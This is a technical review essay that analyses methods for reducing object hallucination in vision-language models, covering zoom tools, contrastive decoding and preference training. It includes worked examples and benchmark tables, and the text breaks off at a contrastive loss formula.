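Most of the gain on V\* comes without the tool, but on HR-Bench 8K, 6.7 points of the 9.4-point gain depend on it. Image size probably explains the difference. Zhao and colleagues give the model at most 10,240 visual tokens per image, enough for about 8 million pixels. The average V\* photograph has 3.6 million, so it fits in full and a crop adds no new pixels. An 8K photograph has to be shrunk to fit, so a crop recovers lost detail, as with the HOTEL sign.

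### Effects on hallucination

Li and colleagues conclude that DyFo also reduces hallucination, because it raised accuracy and F1 on all versions of POPE. Their precision and recall tell a different story about invented objects. These are the rates on the COCO photographs, with $d'$ again measuring how well the model tells present objects from absent ones:

| Model and POPE version | Misses | False alarms | $d'$ |
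|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 14.6% → 7.9% | 5.3% → 9.3% | 2.67 → 2.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 14.9% → 7.8% | 21.5% → 25.4% | 1.83 → 2.08 |
| Qwen2-VL, random | 17.8% → 13.0% | 2.1% → 2.7% | 2.96 → 3.05 |
| Qwen2-VL, adversarial | 18.1% → 12.9% | 10.6% → 13.5% | 2.16 → 2.23 |

DyFo found many objects that the models had overlooked, but it also made them report more objects that weren't there. Li and colleagues ran 18 comparisons, with two models and three collections of photographs, and the false-alarm rate didn't fall in any. Some of the extra reports counted as false alarms may be correct, since a search could find small objects that COCO's annotators missed. But Neuhaus and Hein found few mistakes among POPE's "no" labels, so missed objects are unlikely to explain all of LLaVA's four-point rise.

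The improvement in $d'$ needn't come from looking again, either. The visual expert alone scored 88.9% on the random version, about the same as LLaVA (88.7% in that comparison), while DyFo, which combines the two, scored 91.4%. Two models that make different mistakes can be more accurate together than either is alone, even if neither looks at the image again.

Liu and colleagues didn't find the improvement. In their tests, DyFo scored 84.8 on POPE, compared with 85.4 for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. With 13 billion parameters, the scores were 84.6 and 85.4. Liu and colleagues don't explain why their result differs from Li and colleagues'.

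Among models trained to zoom, FaithTWI did well on hallucination tests. It scored 93.6% on RePOPE, level with PixelReasoner. On HaloQuest, which includes questions with false premises, it scored 70.7%, and CodeV came second with 62.2%. Zhao and colleagues give no scores on these tests for Qwen2.5-VL without this training, so we can't tell whether learning to zoom helped or hurt.

They did test training without the 7.5% of questions in which they had hidden the relevant part of the image and the correct response was that the answer couldn't be determined. Without these questions, the model's score fell from 70.7% to 31.7% on HaloQuest and from 93.6% to 79.7% on RePOPE, but only from 90.1% to 89.4% on V\*. The model could still zoom in on small details almost as well as before, but it was far worse at reporting that something wasn't there.

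### When the search expects to find something

A search has to start from some idea of its target. For the question about the logo on the batter's cap, DyFo will presumably use the phrase "baseball cap", and the expert may return the helmet. Cropping to the helmet then removes much of the context that could have corrected the mistake.

Looking in more places can make this worse. Suppose a model mistakes something else for a cap in 5% of the regions it examines. If it examines ten regions and stops at the first apparent cap, it will report a cap in about 40% of photographs without one ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). To avoid this, it would have to count the regions where it sees no cap as evidence too.

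As a safeguard, DyFo rewards a region only if the expert and the model agree that it matches the phrase. This helps when only one of them is wrong, but a helmet could fool both. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) likewise criticises methods that depend on a single detector because they fail whenever it is wrong. DyFo's extra false alarms on POPE fit this criticism, although a general shift towards "yes" would also produce them.

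Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether models check what they have zoomed in on. On V\*, they let each model request its first crop, then secretly replaced it with an image of the object in question, a random part of the photograph without the object, or a plain black image.

| Model | Denies the object when the crop shows it | Reports the object in a random crop without it | Reports the object in a black image |
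|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes reported that the object was present almost regardless of what the crop contained. When Zhao and colleagues repeated its training, the rate of these false reports rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Rewarding correct final answers evidently didn't train the model to check its crops. CodeV made the opposite error, reporting the object absent in nearly every case, so its low rate of false reports isn't evidence that it checked the crops carefully.

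DeepEyes stated an answer before it received the crop for 88.0% of the questions, and 95.2% of those answers stayed the same afterward. In one case, it wrote that a cart was green and only then zoomed in on the cart. PixelReasoner answered early on only 21.8% of the questions, so its false reports must also have another cause.

This is good evidence that a zoom can contribute nothing to the answer, but it doesn't prove the objection. The objects in V\* are always somewhere in the photograph, so a model that has already found the cart in the full image may describe it correctly and be wrong only about what the crop shows. DeepEyes's early answers could also come from the full image rather than from a guess about carts. Testing the objection would require asking about plausible but absent objects, as HalluScope does, and comparing false alarms with and without the zoom tool.

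FaithTWI suggests that training can largely remove the habit. Before its main training, the model trained on 1,000 worked examples. In some of them, the first crop missed the object, and the example pointed this out and tried again. The model then reported objects that weren't there in 2.2% of the random crops, compared with 96.3% without this stage. It also identified a wrong crop and zoomed again 92.4% of the time, whereas DeepEyes never did.

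In the few cases where FaithTWI's own first crop missed the object, the model zoomed again but still classified the question as unanswerable 48.5% of the time, even though the object was in the photograph.

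## Does subtracting the text-only prediction restore reliance on the image?

Contrastive decoding changes only how the model chooses each word, so it needs no retraining and leaves the original image and the encoder unchanged. The model makes its normal prediction and a second one with the image removed or degraded, then favours words that are more likely in the first than in the second. NoLan, from Ren and colleagues, is one version.

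### The rule

Let $l_m$ be the logits when the model receives the image and the question, and $l_u$ the logits when it receives only the question. The difference $l_m - l_u$ measures how much the image raised or lowered each word. The rule adds a multiple of this difference to the normal logits:

$$l_{\text{final}} = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. Take the picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, for which LLaVA-1.5 answers "seven" with or without the image. With invented logits, and ignoring all other words, the rule works like this:

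| | "seven" | "six" | Probability of "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image, $l_u$ | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| With the image, $l_m$ | 3.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Final, $\alpha = 1$ | 3.0 | 4.0 | 73% |

The image raised "six" by 1.5, which wasn't enough to overtake "seven". The rule adds the 1.5 a second time. Any $\alpha$ above 1/3 would have changed the answer to "six".

People usually describe this as subtracting the language prior, but in terms of probabilities the rule is

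$$p_{\text{final}}(y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid Q) \left[\frac{p(y \mid I, Q)}{p(y \mid Q)}\right]^{1+\alpha}.$$

The first factor is the prior, still at full strength. The ratio in brackets is the image's contribution, which now counts $1 + \alpha$ times. In the example, the prior favours "seven" by 7.4 to 1 and the image favours "six" by 4.5 to 1, so "seven" wins by 1.6 to 1 if the image counts once, but "six" wins by 2.7 to 1 if it counts twice.

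Subtracting the text-only prediction helps if the model had given the image too little weight. If the model had already weighed the image and text correctly, counting the image twice makes its answers worse. If the image made no difference to the logits, then $l_m = l_u$ and the added difference is zero.

The rule can also strengthen some of the associations that cause hallucination. In the earlier dining-room photograph, the table and the murky shape together gave odds of 4.5 to 1 for a chair. The question "Is there a chair?" doesn't mention a table, so suppose the text-only odds are even. The full 4.5 to 1 then counts as the image's contribution, and with $\alpha = 1$ the odds rise to about 20 to 1. The rule therefore amplifies the table's effect on the model's confidence that there is a chair.

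The rule should do better in a long description, because the text-only pass also receives the words written so far. Once the model has written "a plate of food with", the text-only pass will predict "fork" too, so the plate's association with forks no longer counts as evidence from the image.

### What each method subtracts

The main methods differ in where the second prediction comes from and in how strongly they use it.

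| Method | Source of the second prediction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| VCD (visual contrastive decoding) | The same image covered in noise | Fixed, usually 1 |
| ICD (instruction contrastive decoding) | A misleading instruction before the question | Fixed |
| SID (self-introspective decoding) | Only the least informative visual tokens | Fixed |
| M3ID (multi-modal mutual information decoding) | No image | Depends on the length of the answer so far |
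| NoLan-Base | No image | Fixed at 1 |
| NoLan-Plus | No image | 0.8 to 1.6, depending on how much the predictions differ |
| Attention-space guidance | Visual tokens masked inside each attention layer | Fixed for each model, from 0.3 to 2.4 |

Leng and colleagues' VCD relies on noise to hide the objects while leaving the language prior in place. Subtraction can promote a word that was very unlikely in both predictions. VCD depends heavily on a safeguard against this, the adaptive plausibility constraint, which discards every word whose normal probability is less than $\beta$ times that of the most likely word, with $\beta$ usually 0.1.

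M3ID changes its weight as an answer grows because its developers found that models rely less and less on the image. Ren and colleagues found a similar trend in LLaVA-1.5, where the divergence between the predictions made with and without the image fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth. But the text-only pass also receives the words already written, which describe the image, so the two predictions would probably converge even in a model that kept using the image equally.

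NoLan-Plus adjusts its weight at every token. It averages the KL divergence in both directions, calls the result $\gamma$, and sets

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right).$$

The rule increases the weight when the two predictions are close, since Ren and colleagues found them closer when LLaVA answered wrongly. Their average divergences give a rough estimate of how much the weight would vary. For correct answers, the divergences in the two directions average 1.20 and 0.58, so $\gamma = 0.89$ and $\alpha = 1.45$. For wrong answers, they average 0.46 and 0.28, so $\gamma = 0.37$ and $\alpha = 1.59$. In the Snow White example, the lower weight gives "six" a probability of 84%, and the higher weight gives it 87%. Individual questions will vary more than these averages do, but the rule seems close to using a constant weight of about 1.5. The weight is also largest where the difference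 $l_m - l_u$ is smallest, so the increase has little effect.

All the methods that change the logits need a second prediction for every word, which can nearly double the running time. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) avoids most of this extra time by making the comparison inside each attention layer. At the position where the next word begins, the layer computes its usual output $O_{\text{cond}}$. It then sets the scores of all visual tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, and computes a second output $O_{\text{uncond}}$ from the text alone. For example, if the image had 20% of the attention and two words had 30% and 50%, the words get 37.5% and 62.5% in the second computation.

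The second output only approximates a pass without the image. Jo and colleagues point out that earlier layers have already moved visual information into the text tokens. The amount could be large, because the attention-cutting experiments on LLaVA found that visual information mostly reaches the answer through the question's tokens. The masking also gives the text more weight than it normally has.

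To limit the distortion, they remove the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the text-only output. With $\Delta O = O_{\text{cond}} - O_{\text{uncond}}$ and $u$ for the text-only output scaled to length 1, the layer's final output is

$$O_{\text{final}} = O_{\text{cond}} + \gamma\,\big(\Delta O - \langle \Delta O, u\rangle\, u\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the strength of the guidance. Suppose $O_{\text{uncond}} = (2, 0)$, $O_{\text{cond}} = (1, 1)$ and $\gamma = 1$. Plain subtraction would give $(0, 2)$ and remove the text's direction entirely. The corrected rule gives $(1, 2)$, which leaves that direction as it was and doubles the rest. The method therefore amplifies what the image adds, and hardly suppresses the text at all.

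### Gains and their baselines

VCD's benefit is much smaller on a newer model. Xu and colleagues found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE from 0.779 to 0.808, but raised Qwen2.5-VL's only from 0.864 to 0.868, or 12 more correct answers out of 3,000. OPERA, which penalises patterns of overconfidence during decoding without subtracting anything, reached 0.798 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.867 on Qwen2.5-VL.

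Even the larger gain mostly trades false alarms for misses. LLaVA's false alarm rate fell from about 35% to 14%, but its miss rate rose from 9% to 25%, and its F1 dropped slightly, from 0.805 to 0.797. Its $d'$, which corrects for a general lean towards "yes" or "no", hardly changed (1.73 to 1.78).

Ren and colleagues report that NoLan improves accuracy by up to 8.4 points across three models and three collections of photographs. However, their baseline is sampling, which is a poor way to answer yes/no questions. Subtraction also makes sampling less random. Suppose the text-only prediction gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 73%. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap between the two logits doubles and the probability of "yes" rises to 88%. The model still prefers "yes", but sampling now picks "no" about one time in eight instead of one time in four.

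Greedy decoding gets this benefit without a second prediction. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, measured it for the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The last row here comes from their paper and the others from Ren and colleagues:

| Decoding rule, accuracy on COCO photographs | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
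| VCD, sampled | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| NoLan-Base, sampled | 86.7% | 85.6% | 83.2% |
| NoLan-Plus, sampled | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy, nothing subtracted | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

NoLan-Plus and plain greedy decoding differ by at most about 0.2 points. On the random version, the balance of errors is also nearly the same. NoLan-Plus had a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 76.1% in one run, and the greedy figures work out at 97.3% and 76.3%. The results come from two papers, so small differences in set-up could hide a real effect, but I see no sign here that NoLan did more than undo the harm from sampling.

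The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between methods. NoLan-Plus beats M3ID by 16 points (86.7% to 70.3%), but unmodified LLaVA scored only 64.9% in that setting, compared with 81.4% under a different prompt in the same paper. With the second prompt, NoLan-Plus scored nearly the same as VDD (Visual Debias Decoding), another method that contrasts predictions with and without the image (85.52% to 85.49%).

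### The argument that the gains are a mirage

Yin and colleagues attribute contrastive decoding's gains on POPE to a shift in how often the model answers "yes" and to the plausibility constraint, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. They argue that the gains do not reflect any reduction in hallucination.

They used greedy decoding throughout to isolate the first effect. LLaVA answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the questions on the random version, although half the objects were present. When the image was covered in noise, it answered "yes" to 28.2%. VCD subtracts the prediction made from the noisy image, which pushes the answers towards "yes". The share of "yes" answers rose to 46.4%, and accuracy rose too, because LLaVA had been answering "no" too often. On adversarial questions about the GQA photographs, LLaVA already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy.

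Accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are enough to work out the two kinds of error:

| POPE version | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 87.1% → 88.6% | 24% → 15% | 2% → 8% | 2.75 → 2.46 |
| COCO, adversarial | 83.6% → 81.9% | 24% → 15% | 9% → 21% | 2.05 → 1.84 |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% → 78.0% | 15% → 9% | 23% → 35% | 1.77 → 1.74 |

In each case, VCD increased hallucination in the narrow sense of reporting objects that are not in the image. Even where accuracy rose, the model became no better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

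Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods that shift answers towards "yes" without addressing hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random version, VCD scored 88.6%, the added instruction 87.6% and the forced "yes" 89.6%. On the popular and adversarial versions, both shams did at least as well as VCD. The shams were also competitive with two other models.

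For the second argument, they applied the plausibility constraint to ordinary sampling without the subtraction. In one example, LLaVA was asked about a cell phone that wasn't there and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The constraint discards "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so sampling always returns the correct answer, "no". With only two possible answers, the constraint discards one whenever its probability is below about 9%.

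Across three models on the GQA questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. VCD, which includes the constraint, gained 2.0 points, SID 1.2 and ICD 0.9. The claim that the constraint explains nearly all the gains is therefore fair for SID and ICD but too strong for VCD, where it explains about 70%. On the adversarial questions with the smaller LLaVA, VCD with sampling was less accurate (76.4%) than greedy decoding with nothing subtracted (80.9%), which is stronger evidence against VCD.

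Results on captions were no better. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of captions naming an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%.

The sham methods show that a higher POPE score is poor evidence of less hallucination. VCD could still do something useful, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. The caption results and the rise in false alarms are better evidence that it doesn't.

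Yin and colleagues present the shift towards "yes" as consistent, but Xu and colleagues and Jo and colleagues both found a shift towards "no". The direction seems to depend on the baseline. On the adversarial COCO questions, with greedy decoding, VCD ends up with almost the same errors in Jo and colleagues' results (15% misses, 22% false alarms) as in Yin and colleagues' (15% and 21%). But the unmodified LLaVA had 11% misses and 31% false alarms in the first and 24% and 9% in the second, perhaps because the prompts differed. VCD therefore shifted answers towards "no" in the first and towards "yes" in the second. This supports the broader complaint that the gains depend on how lopsided the baseline was.

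### Does the correction find the hallucinations?

A method that reduces hallucination should make "yes" less likely when the object is absent and leave its likelihood unchanged when the object is present. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the critique by testing this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. For the questions LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes", about 3,450 correctly and 260 wrongly, they measured how much each method changed the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no".

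VCD moved the wrong answers towards "yes" by an average of 3.32 and the correct ones by 3.60. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further in the wrong direction. In random pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer, VCD pushed the hallucination less towards "yes" 52.3% of the time, barely more than chance. Adding one constant to the gap for all 9,000 questions, with no second prediction, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods.

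The figures for ICD and SID were 63.9% and 69.1%, so their corrections contain some signal, but Bendre and colleagues consider it too weak to be useful. ICD's average push differs by only 0.11 between the two groups. SID's differs by 1.5, but SID pushes both groups towards "yes". SID's push may also add no information beyond the model's own confidence. Correct answers tend to start with a larger gap, so a push proportional to that gap would separate the groups just as well.

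They also repeated the caption test on newer models. These are the shares of captions that name an absent object:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD, sampled | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID, sampled | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

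Greedy decoding was best for every model. For LLaVA, VCD's correction did worse than random noise of similar size. The share fell from 57.2% to 51.4% when Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction with noise.

They also report that the methods raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them. This result is less convincing because they counted only objects that ended up in the captions. A word is more likely to end up in a caption if the method has just raised its logit, so some of this pattern would appear with any method.

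None of the three methods withholds the image completely, so these experiments do not show whether subtracting a true text-only prediction works better. Lin and colleagues cite the earlier critique as a reason to change the visual features instead.

### Better results in captions

Attention-space guidance has the strongest results in this group. Jo and colleagues state that they used greedy decoding throughout. For captions of up to 128 tokens, the share of captions that named an object not in the image fell from 56.2% to 21% with LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.0% to 10.8% with MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's F1 score, reported alongside CHAIR, rose from 70.6 to 74.4, so its captions probably didn't improve just by leaving objects out. MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 69.8 to 68.0, so some of its improvement may come from captions that mention less.

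LLaVA's baseline looks weak, since Bendre and colleagues got 50.0% with greedy decoding and much longer captions, but 21% would be a large improvement on either figure. The improvement also fits the reasoning above that a text-only comparison should work better in a description, where the words already written reveal the associations.

On POPE, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 84.83% to 86.03%. It improved on adversarial questions (79.13% to 83.23%) but fell on random ones (89.37% to 88.30%). Recall on the adversarial questions dropped from 88.9% to 79.9%, so much of the change is again a shift towards answering "no". Some of the gain may be a real improvement in discrimination, because $d'$ rose from 1.73 to 1.95, but Yin and colleagues' unmodified LLaVA already scored 83.6% on these questions, with a $d'$ of 2.05. Qwen-VL's adversarial accuracy fell slightly, from 84.07% to 83.53%.

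### When the prior is right

Most pictures of Snow White do show seven dwarfs. Suppose one of the seven is half hidden, so the image slightly favours "six". The logits might be 3.0 for "seven" and 2.2 for "six" with the image, and 3.0 and 1.0 without it, as before. The model correctly answers "seven" with 69% probability. Subtraction with $\alpha = 1$ raises the logit for "six" to 3.4, and the probability of "seven" falls to 40%. The answer is now wrong because subtraction weakened the influence of the prior, which had been making up for the poor view.

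Chen and colleagues measured this harm with their pairs of strange and ordinary images. On four-option questions, NoLan raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 4.8 points on the strange images and lowered it by 1.7 on the ordinary ones. With LLaVA-1.6-34B and yes/no questions, the gain was 24.8 points and the loss was 8.7. VCD changed accuracy on the strange images by between −0.9 and +2.6 points, so withholding the image helped more on these images than adding noise did.

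The benefit nearly disappeared on POPE, which uses questions about ordinary photographs. NoLan changed 572 of Qwen3-VL's 9,000 answers, correcting 299 and spoiling 273. On POPEv2, a test with 140 questions, it changed 12 answers, all from right to wrong. Accuracy on absent objects fell by 17.1 points, so NoLan increased the hallucination it was meant to stop.

Chen and colleagues also work out when subtraction is safe. Suppose the visual evidence favours the right answer over every other by at least $\Delta_v$, the prior separates the right answer from any other by at most $R_p$, and other errors come to at most $R_e$. If the model gives the prior a weight of $w$ and the method subtracts it with a weight of $\lambda$, the right answer is certain to win when

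$$|\lambda - w| < \frac{\Delta_v - R_e}{R_p}.$$

With $\Delta_v = 2$, $R_e = 0.5$ and $R_p = 3$, the subtraction can miss the correct weight by up to 0.5. With a poorer view and $\Delta_v = 0.8$, it can miss by up to 0.1. The correct weight may also differ between questions, so one fixed $\lambda$ may not suit them all.

Their remedy, selective prior calibration, appeared in July 2026. It applies to questions with a fixed set of answers:

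1. The model scores each answer $y$ with the image, $s_I(y)$, and without it, $s_P(y)$.
2. A small formula sets $\lambda$ from 13 features of these scores, such as how decisive each set is and whether they favour the same answer.
3. The corrected score is $s_I(y) - \lambda\, s_P(y)$.
4. The method keeps the original answer unless the new one leads by a set margin and the scores fit one of two patterns. In one pattern, for example, the scores with and without the image favour different answers, and the correction picks the one the image favours.

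Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 70 pairs of images and tested it on the other 230. Fitting on both images of each pair teaches it to leave correct answers alone. They ran a stricter and a looser version, which allow losses of up to 4 and 10 points on the ordinary images during fitting. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on strange images, then on ordinary ones:

| | NoLan | Fixed $\lambda = 0.8$ | Selective, strict | Selective, loose |
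|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, four options | +4.8 / −1.7 | +10.4 / −2.2 | +7.8 / +0.4 | +8.3 / −0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, yes/no | +15.2 / −0.9 | +17.4 / −0.9 | +22.2 / −1.7 | +23.9 / −4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6, four options | +11.7 / −3.5 | +11.3 / −0.9 | +7.0 / −0.4 | +12.6 / −2.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, yes/no | +24.8 / −8.7 | +33.0 / −13.9 | +23.9 / −4.8 | +30.0 / −9.1 |

The strict version keeps losses on ordinary images small, especially with four options. But the method for choosing $\lambda$ adds less than the comparison with NoLan suggests. Chen and colleagues rank methods by the gain on strange images plus half the change on ordinary ones. By that measure, the fixed weight beats both selective versions in two of the four rows. The fixed weight also subtracts much more of the text-only prediction than NoLan does. Dividing NoLan's final logits by $1 + \alpha$ leaves the order of the answers unchanged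 and gives $l_m - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, l_u$. NoLan-Base therefore corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, while $\lambda = 0.8$ corresponds to $\alpha = 4$.

The four-option results pass a control that VCD failed. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the text-only scores among the answers, or used scores from another question, nearly all the improvement disappeared. The correction therefore works by lowering the score of the particular answer that the model predicts from the text alone, and random noise would not produce the same improvement.

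The yes/no results are less secure. In the original wording, the right answer was mostly "no" for strange images and "yes" for ordinary ones, so a general shift towards "no" would look like restored reliance on the image. To test for this, Chen and colleagues swapped the two claims in each question, which reverses the correct answers. Where the text-only prediction favoured the ordinary state in both orders, the method still helped after the swap, by 22.7 points for Qwen3-VL and 14.0 for LLaVA-1.6. On the remaining questions, it gained 22.4 and 41.5 points in the original order but lost 3.1 and 14.6 after the swap. These questions made up more than half the set for LLaVA-1.6.

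Selective calibration also can't generate open-ended answers, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. On POPE, the strict version changed only 17 of 9,000 answers, correcting 6 and making 11 wrong.

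## Does further training restore reliance on the image?

Unlike contrastive decoding, which corrects each answer as the model generates it, further training changes the model's weights. It therefore adds no running time and might change how the model uses the image, but it might also just make the model answer "no" more often. Both changes would raise the score equally on a test that asks only about absent objects, so the results also need checking on questions about objects that are present.

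### One question, two answers

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. Take the photograph of a batter in a helmet and the question "What logo is on the baseball cap?". The preferred answer $y_w$ could be "The batter is wearing a helmet, not a cap", and the rejected answer $y_l$ "The cap has a Yankees logo". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

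$$r_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad r_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image and question together, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\beta$ is a constant and $w$ is the weight of the pair. At the start the two models are identical, so $r_w$ and $r_l$ are both zero and the loss is 0.69 for $w = 1$. If training makes the preferred answer about 150 times as likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely, then $r_w = 5$ and $r_l = -5$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.31. Over an answer of fifteen tokens, a 150-fold change is a factor of only 1.4 per token.

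The loss doesn't depend on why the preferred answer became more likely. The model could learn to tell the helmet from a cap, or it could learn to answer questions about logos with a denial. Only pairs in which the object is present and the denial is the rejected answer penalise the second behaviour.

### How HalluVL-DPO builds and weights its pairs

HalluVL-DPO, the training method that Khayatan and colleagues published with HalluScope, trains only the language model, so the visual tokens stay unchanged. An image generator produced the training images from captions, with instructions to leave certain objects out. A detector then checked which objects were present and absent, and about 27,000 images passed.

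Most of the answers come from the model itself. If a question asks about a cap that isn't in the image, the model gives the preferred answer when a hint tells it there is no cap, and its answer without the hint can serve as the rejected one. If the object is present, a false hint leads the model to deny it, and that denial becomes the rejected answer. Khayatan and colleagues keep a pair only if the two answers differ enough in meaning.

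Training only on the description pairs from this procedure shortened Qwen2-VL's captions by more than 70%. The preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185, so the model could lower the loss by writing less. Khayatan and colleagues therefore added pairs of nearly equal length. In some, both answers received a hint, one true and one false. In others, they replaced a sentence of the model's description with a false one, such as "There is a chair visible in the image", and let the model continue from there.

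GPT-5 mini gives each pair of answers a weight of 1 if they have the same meaning, 2 if they name the same objects but differ in details, and 3 if one mentions an object that the other doesn't. Each weight is divided by the average for its type of question. If that average is 2.5, the weights become 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2.

### Rejecting the cap, and rejecting too much

On HalluScope, the share of false presuppositions that LLaVA-1.5 rejected, averaged over the benchmark's two subsets, rose from 5.9% to 84.7%. As before, $d'$ measures how well the model separates present objects from plausible absent ones when asked directly. Antidote is an earlier preference-training method that Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt for comparison.

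| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Present object recognised | Plausible absent object denied | $d'$ | False presupposition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.9% | 58.5% | 1.85 | 5.9% |
| Antidote, tuned | 94.9% | 53.9% | 1.73 | 81.8% |
| HalluVL-DPO, unweighted | 87.4% | 76.5% | 1.87 | 83.5% |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.3% | 81.3% | 1.90 | 84.7% |
| Only pairs with weight 3 | 74.7% | 89.0% | 1.89 | 81.1% |

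For direct questions, nearly all of the improvement comes from a stronger bias toward answering "no". The model correctly denied many more absent objects but also missed many more present ones, while $d'$ hardly changed. Training on the pairs with the sharpest contrast increased this bias the most, and that model missed a quarter of the objects present in the images. Khayatan and colleagues explain that the preferred answer in these pairs is more often a denial, which is why they divide the weights by the average for each type of question.

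Antidote's row is odd. The trained model rejected the premise in 81.8% of images but denied the object in only 53.9% when asked directly. In at least 28% of images, then, it objected to a question about the cap's logo and yet answered "yes" when asked whether there was a cap. LLaVA's original inconsistency ran the other way. The answers still depend on the form of the question, and the training has mainly taught the model to be suspicious of one form. HalluVL-DPO is more consistent, with a gap of 3 points for the weighted version. (Antidote also shows how much a baseline can depend on its settings. With those from its original paper, it rejected 39.9% of the false presuppositions.)

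CP-Bench tests whether a model's objections to a question's premise depend on the image. Half of its 1,500 questions presuppose an object that is in the image, and the other half presuppose one that is not. A model that ignored the image would average 50% across the two halves, no matter how often it objected.

| | False presupposition rejected | True presupposition accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
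| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.5% | 100% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Antidote, tuned | 78.5% | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 73.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.2% | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 75.0% | 69.6% | 72.3% |

The averages of over 70% are good evidence that the objections now depend partly on the image. But both trained models also rejected more than a quarter of the true presuppositions. Some of those rejections may be replies such as "I can't tell", which CP-Bench counts as denials. HalluScope's scoring is even looser. Its judge receives the answer and the object's name but not the question, and it counts any answer that neither mentions nor implies the object as a rejection, so the one-word answer "Nike" might be counted as one.

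The results on descriptions are better. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53% to 14.8% for LLaVA and from 37.8% to 19.4% for Qwen2-VL. The F1 reported alongside CHAIR rose by about six points for both, so the captions didn't improve merely by leaving objects out. On POPE, LLaVA's score fell from 87.6% to 85.7%, while Qwen2-VL's rose by 0.3 points.

HalluScope, CHAIR and POPE all use COCO photographs. HallusionBench includes charts and illusions, and its score is the sum of three accuracies, with a maximum of 300. After the further training, LLaVA's score rose from 81.4 to 87.8 and Qwen2-VL's from 151.2 to 153.6. LLaVA scored higher with VCD, at 103.0. Khayatan and colleagues say that general ability is largely preserved. This is true of Qwen2-VL, but LLaVA fell from 1,493 to 1,315 on the perception half of MME, a general benchmark, and from 38.0 to 35.6 on MM-Vet,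 which tests visual conversation.

Removing one type of training pair at a time mostly lowered results on tests with the same form of question. The exception was pairs in which both answers accept that an object is present but one gives it a wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour. Removing these pairs, which a model can't solve through a general habit of denial, lowered results on every benchmark.

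### Training on images that flip the answer

HalluVL-DPO contrasts two answers to one image. Adversarial contrastive fine-tuning, from Xu and colleagues, contrasts two versions of an image. It starts from the tiny changes to the pixels that they had used to argue that LLaVA's visual features are fragile. The original image, which the model answers correctly, becomes the positive example $X^+$, and the altered copy that flips the answer becomes the negative $X^-$. With $t$ for the embedding of a matching text, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for those of the two images, and $\psi$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

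$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\psi(t, z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\psi(t, z^+)/\tau} + e^{\psi(t, z^-)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.05 .$$

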